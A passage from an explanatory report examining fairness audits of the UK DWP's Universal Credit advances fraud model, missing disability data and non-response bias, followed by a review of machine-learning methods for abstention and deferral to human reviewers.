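| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
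| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 comes from a very small and unusual group, since most people over 66 can't claim Universal Credit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more troubling, because the model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and staff were much less likely to refuse them afterwards. These older claimants were therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to go through a check that ended in approval. Disability is more common at 60 than at 40, but DWP could not examine age and disability together.

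DWP counts a result as good if both ratios move in the same direction. By this standard, the results for couples and for people who reported an illness were good, while those for older claimants and non-UK nationals gave the department reason to retrain the model.

This test is lenient for some groups and odd for others. A more familiar standard is that a flag should be equally reliable whoever receives it. Non-UK nationals come close to meeting it, because staff refused their flagged requests about as often as those of UK nationals, although the model flagged far more of them. Couples fall far short, because a flag on a couple's request was only about a quarter as likely to end in refusal. DWP still classed the result as good because the model also flagged couples slightly less often.

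The same applies to illness. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 1,000 claimants who report no illness, and staff refuse 20 of those 100. DWP's ratios would then imply 37 flags and about four refusals per 1,000 claimants who report an illness. Fewer claimants with a reported illness would face an unnecessary check, but about 89% of those flagged would have acceptable claims, compared with 80% of flagged claimants who report no illness.

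### The missing category

An internal DWP analysis from February 2024 did cover disability. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes the document, which DWP released to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. DWP found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for age, disability, marital status and nationality, but had no immediate concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment.

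Officials redacted the direction of the disability disparity, so the public could not tell whether the model flagged disabled people too often or too rarely. They argued that disclosure would help people game the system. According to the analysis, the Department for Work and Pensions expected a disparity for disabled claimants because they tend to qualify for higher payments.

The charity Public Law Project had earlier given MPs evidence that an automated system for advances discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities, as it recounts in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. DWP admitted to the MPs that the pilot "did not work very well at first" and promised to test new models on small groups before using them widely.

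By July 2025 the label "disability" had changed to "reported illness", and "marital status" to "couple contract". Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that has obtained internal DWP documents, maintains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department uses reported illness as a proxy for disability. DWP rules this out in its published assessment and warns readers not to draw conclusions about any protected characteristic from it. If the 2024 analysis relied on the same answer about illness, the new label is more accurate, but DWP has never measured how the model treats disabled people.

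### Why reported illness is not disability

The answer comes from a claim form that asks, "Do you have any disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions?" A claimant with a short illness can truthfully say yes without being disabled under the Equality Act, which generally requires a substantial and long-term effect on daily life. A disabled claimant can also say no, for any of the reasons disability goes unrecorded elsewhere.

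Fear is one of those reasons. Claimants with mental health problems told the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity, that they were afraid to share health information in case DWP refused their application and left them with no income. CPAG (2023) found that DWP sometimes assigned people who didn't disclose their health problems to the wrong group for work requirements. An advance comes at the start of a claim, when DWP may know only what a person chooses to say about their health.

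The 0.37 in DWP's table compares people who disclosed an illness with everyone who said no. That second group includes healthy claimants, disabled people who did not disclose their disability, and fraudsters who said no because it suited them. The invented figures below show how misleading this comparison can be.

| | Requests | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, reported an illness | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
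| Disabled, reported no illness | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% |
| Not disabled, reported no illness | 8,000 | 370 | 4.6% |

The model flags 2% of people who reported an illness and 5.4% of everyone else, which gives DWP's ratio of 0.37. But it flags 7% of disabled people and 4.6% of the rest, a ratio of 1.5. DWP treats a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as a disparity large enough to matter. An auditor with only the claim form would conclude that the model is lenient towards ill people, even though it flags disabled people more often than others.

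Nobody outside DWP knows whether anything like this is happening. The true ratio for disabled people could also be below 0.37. The published number is compatible with both possibilities, so it is weak evidence of fairness to disabled people.

### When silence counts as fraud

DWP calls a referral correct if staff refuse to pay the advance. This is a reasonable measure if staff refuse only when they find fraud. But when staff ask for more information, some genuine claimants may not reply because they are in hospital, have no phone credit or can't face an official letter. The assessment does not explain how unanswered requests for evidence are counted. If staff refuse these claims, the refusals count as fraud that the model caught.

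Suppose the model flags 100 requests from each of two groups, and 10 in each group are fraudulent. Staff ask everyone for evidence and refuse anyone who doesn't send it. All the fraudsters fail the check. In the first group, 5 of the 90 genuine claimants don't reply. In the second group, where more people are in crisis, 30 of the 90 don't reply.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests | 10 | 10 |
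| Genuine claimants who don't reply | 5 | 30 |
| Refusals counted as correct referrals | 15 | 40 |

The model now appears to be right 15% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second, although the true figure is 10% in both. Its apparent accuracy rises as more vulnerable people fail to respond. If the model also flagged the second group more often, the two ratios would move in the same direction and the result would count as good under DWP's test.

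Retraining could make this worse. The model learns from the outcomes of past advance requests, so any requests refused because the claimant didn't reply would teach it to flag more claims like these. As with selective labels, the new outcomes would then seem to confirm the model's flags.

DWP's figures show no sign of this among people who told the department they were ill, since staff refused their flagged requests about half as often as other people's. Disclosure may help, because an employee who knows about an illness can allow for it. People who did not disclose an illness are counted in the comparison group, so the figures would not show any refusals caused by their silence.

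Another DWP operation shows why the reason for a refusal matters. The Risk Review Team uses data matching, not the advances model, to find suspicious Universal Credit claims already in payment. Currie and Spring cite a 2022 parliamentary answer that 177,638 claims had been suspended, of which 7,221 had been reinstated. Organised fraud had surged during the pandemic, so many of the other 96% were probably false claims that nobody would defend. Some may have belonged to people who never managed to respond, but the totals don't show how many there were of each. The MP Kate Osamor told Parliament about 29 constituents whose benefits had stopped during these reviews, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria.

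### The department's defence

DWP has a serious case for using the model. Its earlier process required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before getting an advance. An appointment is harder on someone who can't travel, or who panics in an office, than a score that most people never notice. DWP also could not realistically drop checks altogether. In 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO), which scrutinises public spending, estimated advances fraud at £100 million to £150 million over 18 months.

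The safeguards also answer some common objections. Computer Weekly pointed out that the 2024 analysis didn't mention automation bias, the tendency of staff to trust a computer's judgement. Hiding the score and mixing in low-risk requests are sensible precautions, because employees can't assume that every referral is suspicious. DWP also explains why unequal flagging doesn't have to mean unequal treatment. Fraudsters lie about their circumstances, and many claim to be over 25 because the payment is higher, so honest people over 25 can resemble them on paper.

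None of these safeguards helps a claimant who can't respond. An employee who reviews "all available information" works from the same incomplete record the model used, unless someone finds out what is missing. Appealing also takes energy and some understanding of the system, which people in crisis tend to lack.

The benefits are smaller than the ratio of three suggests. In the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), DWP's most senior official told MPs that the direct savings were less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected, or at most about £700 per request. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP would not clarify whether the savings had exceeded the cost of the model.

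Schofield argues that DWP's controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud indirectly. Estimated fraud in advances did fall, to between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 and to between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. But the model went live in May 2022, after 2021–22 had ended, so it can't explain the fall up to that year. DWP has no programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances, and infers the amount from its wider statistics.

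These figures don't include the number of people the model inconvenienced. If staff refused half of the flagged requests, the 7,000 refusals came with 7,000 checks that ended in payment; if they refused one in ten, there were 63,000 such checks. For most people, the check may have meant a day's wait, which many would accept to prevent fraud. It is harder to judge whether that trade-off is acceptable for disabled claimants, because nobody knows how many of the checks involved them.

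DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) is about an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The permanent secretary sent it to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee on 10 July 2026, and the committee published it on 3 September. Effectiveness and fairness need separate tests, since a model can save money while most of its unnecessary checks fall on one group.

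### From advances to existing claims

A mistake in a Targeted Case Review can affect someone's regular income, unlike a mistake about an advance, which affects a loan at the start of a claim. In these reviews, DWP asks people who already receive Universal Credit to prove that their payments are right. Stevens explains in *DWP's Targeted Case Review* that people become eligible for review after six months on the benefit. DWP can recover overpayments and suspend payments, and advisers should check whether any suspension is lawful.

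The programme involves far more cases than the advances model's refusals. NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports 1.15 million reviews by March 2025, carried out by around 6,000 staff. DWP wants the reviews to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, according to its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

At first, DWP used data matching and other automated rules to choose which awards to review. About 32% of the awards in these early reviews contained inaccuracies. The NAO noted that this was similar to the rate in DWP's random samples, so the targeting had done little better than chance. About two-thirds of the people reviewed had correct awards. The strongest argument for trying a model here is that better selection could spare many such people a review.

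Reviews could also fall disproportionately on the wrong people. The NAO warned of an inherent risk that machine learning would be biased towards selecting vulnerable people or those with protected characteristics. A disabled person's claim may be complicated by a carer, a lodger, an adapted home and an income that varies with their health, and a model could flag any of these as unusual.

NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) recorded that DWP had one machine learning model in use and four in development or testing. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to select claims for Targeted Case Reviews. DWP said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

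A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026, *Social Security Benefits*). The minister replied that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. The answer depends on the word "directly", because the advances model estimates the probability of fraud and refers requests to an employee who is not a fraud investigator. The distinction may not matter much to a claimant who has to produce evidence before being paid.

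Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the scheme. They conclude that the scheme raises significant questions about whether DWP can maintain a fair process. Interviews with 22 people can't show how common a problem is. They can reveal experiences that DWP's statistics leave out, though probably not those of people who were too unwell to take part. The same research group at York Law School has worked with an advice charity on a longer project, and the project's September 2026 report on making the reviews fairer is in Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*.

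Having the right information on file doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes the case of a 64-year-old woman in Bristol. A DWP assessment in 2018 had recorded a past suicide attempt, and the department had treated her as unfit for work-related activity ever since. It began a review in August 2024 and ended it in July 2025 by demanding nearly £2,000. Her GP warned DWP that she was at risk of suicide.

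DWP opened another review within three months, although it is supposed to wait at least six. It apologised, restarted the review in March 2026, finished it in May and began another in November. The Independent Case Examiner, which handles complaints that DWP can't resolve, found that the department had failed to follow up her requests to speak to its welfare team. DWP apologised for her distress and told her she would face no further reviews.

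This is one person's experience, and it doesn't show that a model selected her. It does show a problem that no imputation method can fix, because DWP already knew about her condition and still carried out the reviews. A selection model could predict fraud risk perfectly and still do serious harm if nobody considers how a review would affect the person.

### When databases or scores decide

Existing records, rather than missing ones, caused problems for applicants to South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, a small monthly payment for adults with little or no income. Applicants described their circumstances, and the social security agency checked what they said against government databases and bank records. If a check suggested another source of income, it overrode the applicant's account. An old employment record could count against someone who had since lost the job, and money from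 a relative could look like earnings.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found the vetting invalid, and the government sought leave to appeal. Under the UK model, an employee can at least ask for an explanation, whereas in South Africa officials relied on the database over what applicants said. A wrong entry of this kind does as much damage as a missing one, and it harms people who applied, answered the questions and told the truth.

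Australia plans to use a scored assessment to set each person's budget under its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. In September 2025 the scheme announced that it would use a tool called I-CAN. With this tool, a trained assessor interviews the person about the support they need in different areas of life.

This avoids DWP's main difficulty, because everyone in the scheme has already established that they have a disability and is asked about it. The interview can still miss things, though. Someone with a fluctuating condition may be assessed in a good week, and a person who is used to managing alone may understate how hard it is. As in disability surveys, a relative may also have to answer for someone who finds it difficult to communicate.

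A low score then looks like a low need. It is also more persuasive than an empty file, because an official has met the person and completed every field. It therefore matters a lot whether participants can submit evidence from outside the interview, such as a report from a long-time therapist, and whether that evidence can change the budget.

### What an audit should disclose

An audit with incomplete group data can still be informative if it shows how much is missing. Under its 70% threshold, DWP gives no result where it could give a partial one. This protects readers from misleading estimates, which are a real risk, but it also hides how wide the uncertainty is.

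Suppose a claim form asks whether the applicant is disabled. The model flags 1,000 requests and passes 20,000. These are the answers:

| | Disabled | Not disabled | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 480 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 12,000 | 5,000 |

Among applicants who answered the disability question, the model flagged 3.8% of disabled people and 3.8% of the others, a ratio of exactly 1. Only 60% of flagged applicants answered, so under DWP's rule the department would publish nothing. But it could still calculate the range of possible ratios. If all 400 flagged applicants who didn't answer were disabled, and none of the 5,000 unflagged applicants who didn't answer were, the ratio would be 5.4. In the reverse case, it would be 0.22.

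As with missing outcomes, a stated assumption narrows the range. One in five people who answered was disabled. If the share among those who didn't answer is between one in five and two in five, in both the flagged and unflagged groups, the ratio lies between 0.76 and 1.52. It could still fall outside DWP's limits of 0.80 and 1.25 in either direction, so the data can't rule out a disparity large enough to matter.

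Passing the threshold would not solve the problem. If 70% of flagged applicants had answered, with the same share of them disabled, the range without assumptions would still run from about 0.26 to 4. Response rates of 69% and 70% leave almost the same uncertainty, but a single cut-off makes the first look useless and the second safe. An audit should therefore give the response rate for each characteristic, separately for flagged and unflagged people, but the 2025 assessment gives neither.

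Raw counts matter as much as ratios. For each group, readers need to know the number of requests the model scored, the number it flagged, and the numbers that staff refused and approved. They could then work out how many legitimate claimants went through a check. If a group is so small that its figures might identify someone, an auditor can combine several years of data.

Audits should record the reason for each refusal. An auditor could then separate cases in which staff found evidence of fraud from those in which the claimant didn't reply, sent the wrong document or withdrew the request. Following up a random sample of the people who never replied would show how many had genuine claims. Audits should break down payment delays too. The wait for the slowest tenth of approved claims is more useful than the median, especially if it is reported separately for people with a known health condition.

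DWP argues that disclosure helps fraudsters. In December 2024, the minister refused a request to publish an equality assessment done before the model was introduced, saying that publication would undermine the model (Western, 2024, *Department for Work and Pensions*). This is a reasonable argument for withholding the model's inputs and threshold, but a much weaker one for withholding response rates and reasons for refusal, which would not tell anyone how to word a false claim. DWP has already published ratios for age and nationality, which reveal more.

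An auditor might also find disability data in work capability assessments, which some people who ask for an advance later go through, as the woman in Bristol did. Linking the assessment results to past scores would show how the model had treated people whom DWP later recognised as disabled. The sample would leave out anyone who dropped their claim before an assessment, so the model's treatment of disabled people would probably look better than it was. Even so, the assessments would measure disability better than a tick on the first form, and DWP would not have to ask new claimants any more questions.

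Other institutions and lawyers also rely on audit findings. When a UK watchdog for the rights of EU citizens looked into the advances model, it discussed the fairness assessment with DWP and used the transparency record (IMA, 2026). Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* suggests that claimants could in principle challenge this kind of profiling as discriminatory, and cites the published disparities for age, reported illness, nationality and couple status. A disabled claimant bringing such a case would have no disability figure to cite.

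DWP found "minimal concerns of discrimination" after measuring one of nine protected characteristics, and for that one it found disparities serious enough to justify retraining the model. It had not measured disability, so the evidence supported only the narrower conclusion that the department did not know whether the model discriminated against disabled people.

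## When a model should defer, and whether it can tell

DWP's advances model sends a request to an employee when the estimated risk of fraud is high. Developers can also build a model that hands over a case when its own prediction is likely to be wrong. Abstention means giving no prediction, and deferral means passing the case to a person or another process. Both seem like natural safeguards for people with thin records, but they work only if the data shows that a record is thin.

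### The classical rule for abstaining

C. K. Chow set out the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Suppose that a wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and an abstention costs c. The aim is to make the average cost per case as low as possible. For each case, the model:

1. estimates the probability of every possible outcome;
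2. picks the likeliest outcome and subtracts its probability from 1, which gives the chance of a mistake;
3. predicts that outcome if the chance of a mistake is below c, and abstains otherwise.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two outcomes. If c is 0.2, the model predicts harm when the risk is above 80%, predicts no harm when the risk is below 20%, and abstains in between.

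*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for abstaining vary from case to case. This suits benefit decisions, because a week's wait hurts a claimant with no savings more than one with a month's rent in the bank.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule minimizes expected loss only if the probability estimates are correct. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class. An agency could then require more certainty before predicting "no harm" than before predicting "harm".

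Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. Novelty means the new case is unlike anything in the training data. Ambiguity means the model can't recover the right answer from the inputs, for example because cases with the same entries have different outcomes. Ambiguity can arise because the inputs omit the information that would distinguish the cases, and more training data of the same kind does not fix this.

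### Learning to defer

Chow's rule takes no account of who handles the case next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at detecting a non-pigmented form of skin cancer. If the doctor who takes over is even worse at it, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence. They therefore train the model on the results of the whole system, with this loss for each case:

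(1 − s) × L(model) + s × (L(reviewer) + fee)

Here s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it predicts, L is the penalty for a wrong or poor prediction, and the fee is an optional penalty for each deferral. If the reviewer's penalty were the same in every case, this would be ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty.

Training requires past cases that include the recorded inputs, the outcome and the reviewer's decision. For each case, the model produces a prediction and a probability of deferring. The training program uses that probability to choose at random whether to defer, calculates the loss, and adjusts the model to reduce it. Once in use, the model defers whenever the probability is above 50%. Developers can add a penalty for unequal error rates between groups if they know each person's group.

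Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when all mistakes cost the same. The model should defer if the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model, given what is on file. To learn this rule, they treat "defer" as one more outcome that the model can choose. The model divides a total of 100% among the real outcomes and "defer", and the loss for each case is

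−log(share for the true outcome) − [1 if the reviewer was right, otherwise 0] × log(share for "defer")

Suppose harm follows in 30% of cases with a certain kind of file, and reviewers are right in 90% of them. The loss is lowest when the model gives 37% to "no harm", 16% to "harm" and 47% to "defer", so it defers because that option has the largest share. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best rule if the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

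They also show why developers should train both parts together. A simple model trained alone may fit neither of two different groups well. If reviewers already judge one group accurately, joint training can fit the model to the other.

Both methods allow for reviewers having information the model lacks. The model can learn that reviewers do better on a certain kind of file without learning why. But the decision to defer depends only on what is on file, so if two people have identical files, the model defers on both or on neither.

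### Why confidence fails when the need is hidden

In the thousand-person example, 900 people have a recorded zero for crisis contacts, and 100 of them are hidden cases. Suppose the 800 people with no crisis have a 1% risk of harm and the 100 hidden cases have a 30% risk.

| People with a recorded zero | Number | True risk | People harmed | Prediction if all harm is recorded | Prediction if the hidden group's harm is not |
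|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 800 | 1% | 8 | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Hidden crisis | 100 | 30% | 30 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

With complete outcomes, the model learns that 38 of the 900 people came to harm and gives everyone a risk of 4.2%. This prediction is perfectly calibrated, because 4.2% of the people who receive it are harmed. But it is about four times too high for 800 people and seven times too low for the other 100.

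The model would predict "no harm" with 95.8% confidence, so under Chow's rule it would abstain only if the penalty for abstaining were less than 0.042. If nobody records the hidden group's harm, the predicted risk falls to about 1% and the confidence rises to 99%, so the missing outcome data make the model look more reliable.

Measures of the model's uncertainty don't reveal the problem either. Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, list three reasons for not knowing how someone will respond to a treatment. The data may include too few similar people, nearly all the similar people may have been treated or nearly all untreated, or an important factor may be unrecorded. A common check for the first two is to fit many models to the same data and compare their predictions. The predictions differ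 where data are sparse and are similar where data are plentiful, even if an unrecorded factor has biased them all in the same direction. Recorded zeros are plentiful, so the models' predictions would all be close to 4.2%.

Learning to defer could do better, because reviewers may notice a crisis that isn't on file, but this depends on how the system weighs different mistakes. If reviewers recognised 30 of the 38 people heading for harm and wrongly flagged 40 of the other 862, they would make 48 mistakes, while a model that predicted "no harm" for everyone would make 38. A system that weighs all mistakes equally would therefore leave all 900 people with the model, even though reviewers would have found most of those in danger.

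Unrecorded harm makes the reviewers look even worse. If 24 of their 30 correct warnings were about hidden people whose harm nobody recorded, those 24 would appear as false alarms in the training data. The reviewers would then seem to make 66 mistakes and the model only 8.

### A rule that allows for hidden cases

An agency can avoid counting all mistakes equally by comparing the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose that a harm costs 100, a review costs 2, and a review prevents 80% of the harm that would otherwise occur. Without a review, the expected cost for each person is 100 × risk. With one, it is 2 + 20 × risk. The agency should therefore defer when

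share of harm that review prevents × cost of harm × risk > cost of review

or, with these values, when the risk is above 2.5%. The rule defers at 4.2% and does not defer at 1%. If the agency reviewed all 900 people, it would spend 1,800 and prevent about 30 harms, worth 3,040.

The risk in this formula has to include the hidden cases. If q is the share of recorded zeros that hide a crisis, the risk is q × 30% + (1 − q) × 1%, which exceeds 2.5% when q is above about 5%. The agency only needs to know whether the share is above or below that level, not its exact value or exactly who is hidden.

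That number has to come from outside the file, through a survey of people with recorded zeros, a sample of files linked to another organization's records, or reviews of a random sample of low-scoring cases.

The sample has to be fairly large. If 8 of 200 randomly chosen people come to harm, the true risk is probably between 2% and 8%, which is too wide a range to tell whether it is above 2.5%. If 42 of 1,000 do, the risk is probably between 3.1% and 5.6%. Staff who find someone in crisis will usually help, which lowers the rate of harm in the sample. The agency should therefore also record the need that staff found.

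While the range still includes the threshold, the agency has to decide without knowing which side of it the risk is on. Dominitz and Manski describe one option, minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If the risk is 8%, an agency that doesn't review these people loses 4.4 per person. If the risk is 2%, an agency that reviews them loses only 0.4. Minimax regret therefore favours reviewing them.

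The result depends just as much on how well reviews work. If they prevent 40% of harm instead of 80%, the threshold rises to 5% and the rule no longer calls for deferral. For suicide, even 40% may be optimistic, since evaluations of REACH VET found no association between the program and deaths. The threshold also has to account for the burden a review places on the person, which may be small for a phone call and large for a demand for documents that stops someone's benefits.

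### Whether reviewers can tell the cases apart

A review is useful only if reviewers can distinguish between people whom the model can't tell apart. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) separates this question from whether experts are more accurate than a model, because experts can be less accurate overall and still have information that no model could get from the recorded inputs.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a way to test for such information. They first group cases so that, within each group, the predictions of every model in a chosen set have at most a negligible covariance with the outcomes. They then check whether experts' judgements have more than a negligible covariance with the outcomes in a group. If so, using those judgements within the group lowers the squared error by at least four times the square of that covariance,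 apart from a small approximation term.

They applied this to eight leading models that diagnosed a partly or fully collapsed lung from 500 chest X-rays. For 148 of the X-rays, or 29.6%, every model predicted a collapse. In this group, three radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients without a collapse, but missed between 7% and 27% of those with one. The correct answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so the test partly measures whether radiologists agree with each other.

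The radiologists and the models had only the X-rays, and Alur and colleagues expect a doctor who can examine the patient to add more. Similarly, a welfare caseworker who phones a claimant may learn about a crisis, while one who rereads the file will find the same zero the model was given. An agency could compare the two kinds of review by randomly assigning a sample of cases with recorded zeros to one or the other.

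### Signals that do not depend on confidence

Novelty detection is a common alternative to confidence scores. A detector compares each new file with the training data and rejects any that look unfamiliar. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that it can run as a separate filter before the model makes any prediction. The detector can catch a broken sensor or a change in the population, and might catch an agency's file after a data feed fails and leaves several fields blank at once.

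The detector would not catch the hidden people in the thousand-person example, because their files show the most common entry. If it rejected anyone, it would be more likely to reject the 100 people with five recorded contacts, whom the model can already identify easily.

#### Prediction intervals

A model can also predict a range instead of a single value. Conformal prediction measures how far the model's predictions missed in held-out cases, then makes the range wide enough to include, say, 90% of outcomes. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proves that this guarantee still holds on average when developers fill in missing inputs by almost any method. But it may not hold for people with a particular pattern of gaps. In the example of 500 applicants, the ranges might include the true outcome for 90% of applicants overall, but for 95% of the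 300 who answered the question about crisis and only 82.5% of the 200 who left it blank.

Several newer methods aim to give each pattern of gaps its own guarantee. Zaffran and colleagues hide more values in the data they use to set the ranges. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025), Fan, Park and colleagues fill in the gaps, hide the values in the held-out cases that the new person is missing, and reweight to correct the result. They report much narrower ranges than earlier methods with the same guarantee. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proposes two more methods for the same problem. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) proves a guarantee for each input separately, so the range reaches its target among everyone missing that input.

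These methods can help identify cases that a model should defer. Suppose the target is 85% and the outcome is whether an applicant loses their home. A model that fills in the blank estimates a 14% risk, so predicting only "keeps home" seems to meet the target. But the true risk among applicants with a blank is 24%, so a method with a guarantee for that group has to include both outcomes. An agency could send cases with both outcomes to a caseworker.

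The guarantees from Fan and colleagues and *Beyond Imputation* cover values missing for any reason, including values missing not at random. But all of these methods work only if the blank is visible, and a false zero counts as a recorded value. In the thousand-person example, suppose a model predicts a need of exactly 5 for people with five recorded contacts and exactly 0 for everyone else. It is right for 900 of the 1,000 people, so it reaches a 90% target without any margin around its predictions, even though it is wrong about all 100 hidden people.

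#### Worst-case limits

An agency could instead assume the worst about what it can't see. Manski's bounds need no assumptions about missing outcomes, but they are usually too wide for the agency to single out particular people. If everyone with a recorded zero could come to harm, a cautious rule sends them all for review.

Jesson and colleagues use a narrower limit for decisions about treatment. They assume that unrecorded factors multiplied or divided a person's odds of getting a treatment by at most a chosen number, Γ (gamma). If the chance of treatment based on the file is 50% and Γ is 3, the true chance could be anywhere between 25% and 75%. A Γ of 1 means that no unrecorded factor influenced who got the treatment. They use this limit to calculate a range for the treatment's effect on each person, and widen the range where similar cases are scarce. If the range includes zero, they suggest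 deferring, because the treatment might help or harm. *B-Learner* (2023) uses the same rule but calculates the range differently.

The right value of Γ, which sets how much hidden influence to assume, can't be determined from the data, and a wrong choice can make the treatment policy much worse. In one simulation by Jesson and colleagues, the true Γ was about 4.5. The policy's error was 0.13 on their scale when they assumed the right value, but 3.99 when they assumed 1.6. When the true value was 1.6, assuming 4.5 raised the error only from 0.07 to 0.38. Assuming too little hidden influence therefore raised the error much more than assuming too much, although the data were artificial and the default was not to treat.

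*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) combines such limits with a rule for sending some cases to people, because people can act on facts missing from the data. This argument is convincing for a doctor who can see the patient, but weaker for an official whose only source is the file.

### Asking one more question

An agency can try to obtain the missing fact instead of sending the whole case for review. Jesson and colleagues mention adding background information as one response to an uncertain estimate. The value of doing so depends on whether the fact would change what the agency does.

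A question is worth at most what the agency would gain if its answers revealed every hidden case. With the earlier costs, reviewing only the 100 hidden people would prevent 24 harms for a net gain of 2,200, while reviewing all 900 people would give a net gain of 1,240. Perfect information would therefore be worth 960, or just over 1 per person, and the agency should not pay more than that for any question.

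In practice, answers are imperfect and some people don't reply. Suppose that a text message asking people whether they are in crisis costs 0.2 per person and that 210 of the 900 don't answer.

| Reply | No crisis | Hidden crisis | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 | 40 | 15.5% |
| No | 600 | 10 | 1.5% |
| No reply | 160 | 50 | 7.9% |

Under the 2.5% threshold, the agency should review people who say yes and people who don't reply. That means 290 reviews instead of 900. They would prevent about 23 harms, and the net gain would be 1,560 after paying for the messages. Reviewing everyone would prevent about seven more harms, because it would include people who say no, but the net gain would be smaller.

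If the agency treats silence as a no and reviews only those who said yes, it prevents about 10 harms and the net gain falls to 652, which is worse than reviewing everyone without asking. Half of the hidden group in this example doesn't reply, so silence is one of the strongest signals the agency has. The advantage disappears if people in crisis reply as often as everyone else, and it would also change if the agency punished people for not replying.

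A question can also do harm because claimants who fear losing their benefits may answer no even when they are in crisis, as the people who spoke to CPAG suggest. They might answer differently if a charity asked, or if the agency promised not to use the answer to check their entitlement. The agency should therefore test the question on a random sample and find out how many of those who said no were in crisis before it relies on the answers to decide whom to leave alone.

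### When abstaining widens gaps between groups

Even where confidence scores work on average, abstention can make a model less fair. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models that abstained when their confidence was low, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models tend to rely on misleading clues. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more often, but it rose less, or even fell, for the groups with the lowest accuracy.

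When the models made predictions for only half of the cases in one dataset of sentence pairs, instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% in the next group. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst-off group fell as the models abstained more often.

Abstention can lower a group's accuracy because it removes the cases the model is least confident about, and those are not always the ones it gets wrong. Suppose a model is right about 40 people in a group of 100 and wrong about 60. If it abstains on the 50 people it is least confident about, and it was right about 25 of them, it is left with 15 correct predictions and 35 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls from 40% to 30%. Jones and colleagues proved that, when confidence follows a certain symmetric pattern, more abstention always lowers accuracy in groups where the model starts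 below 50% and never lowers it in groups where the model starts above 50%.

One of their datasets resembles the problem of missing care. The task was to find fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Models learned to look for tubes and other devices, so they did badly on patients who had fluid but no device. Those patients are the most important to find, since they may not have been diagnosed or treated. Letting the models abstain did not reliably help these patients, because the models often classified them as healthy with high confidence.

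Jones and colleagues found that training models to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss, largely solved the problem in their data. Accuracy in the worst-off groups then rose consistently as the models abstained more. However, this method requires a group label for each person during training, and an agency can't label people as hidden cases if it doesn't know who they are. A random review could provide labels for a sample.

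#### Too many abstentions

A model can also abstain too often on a group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated among people who are under-represented in the data, so abstention rules based on it can amplify existing disparities. Excessive abstention is more likely for people with visible gaps in their files, because their predictions may be less certain. People with false zeros are more likely to get a confident wrong answer. An agency that checks only how often its model defers in each group could therefore see a low rate for hidden people and take it as a good sign.

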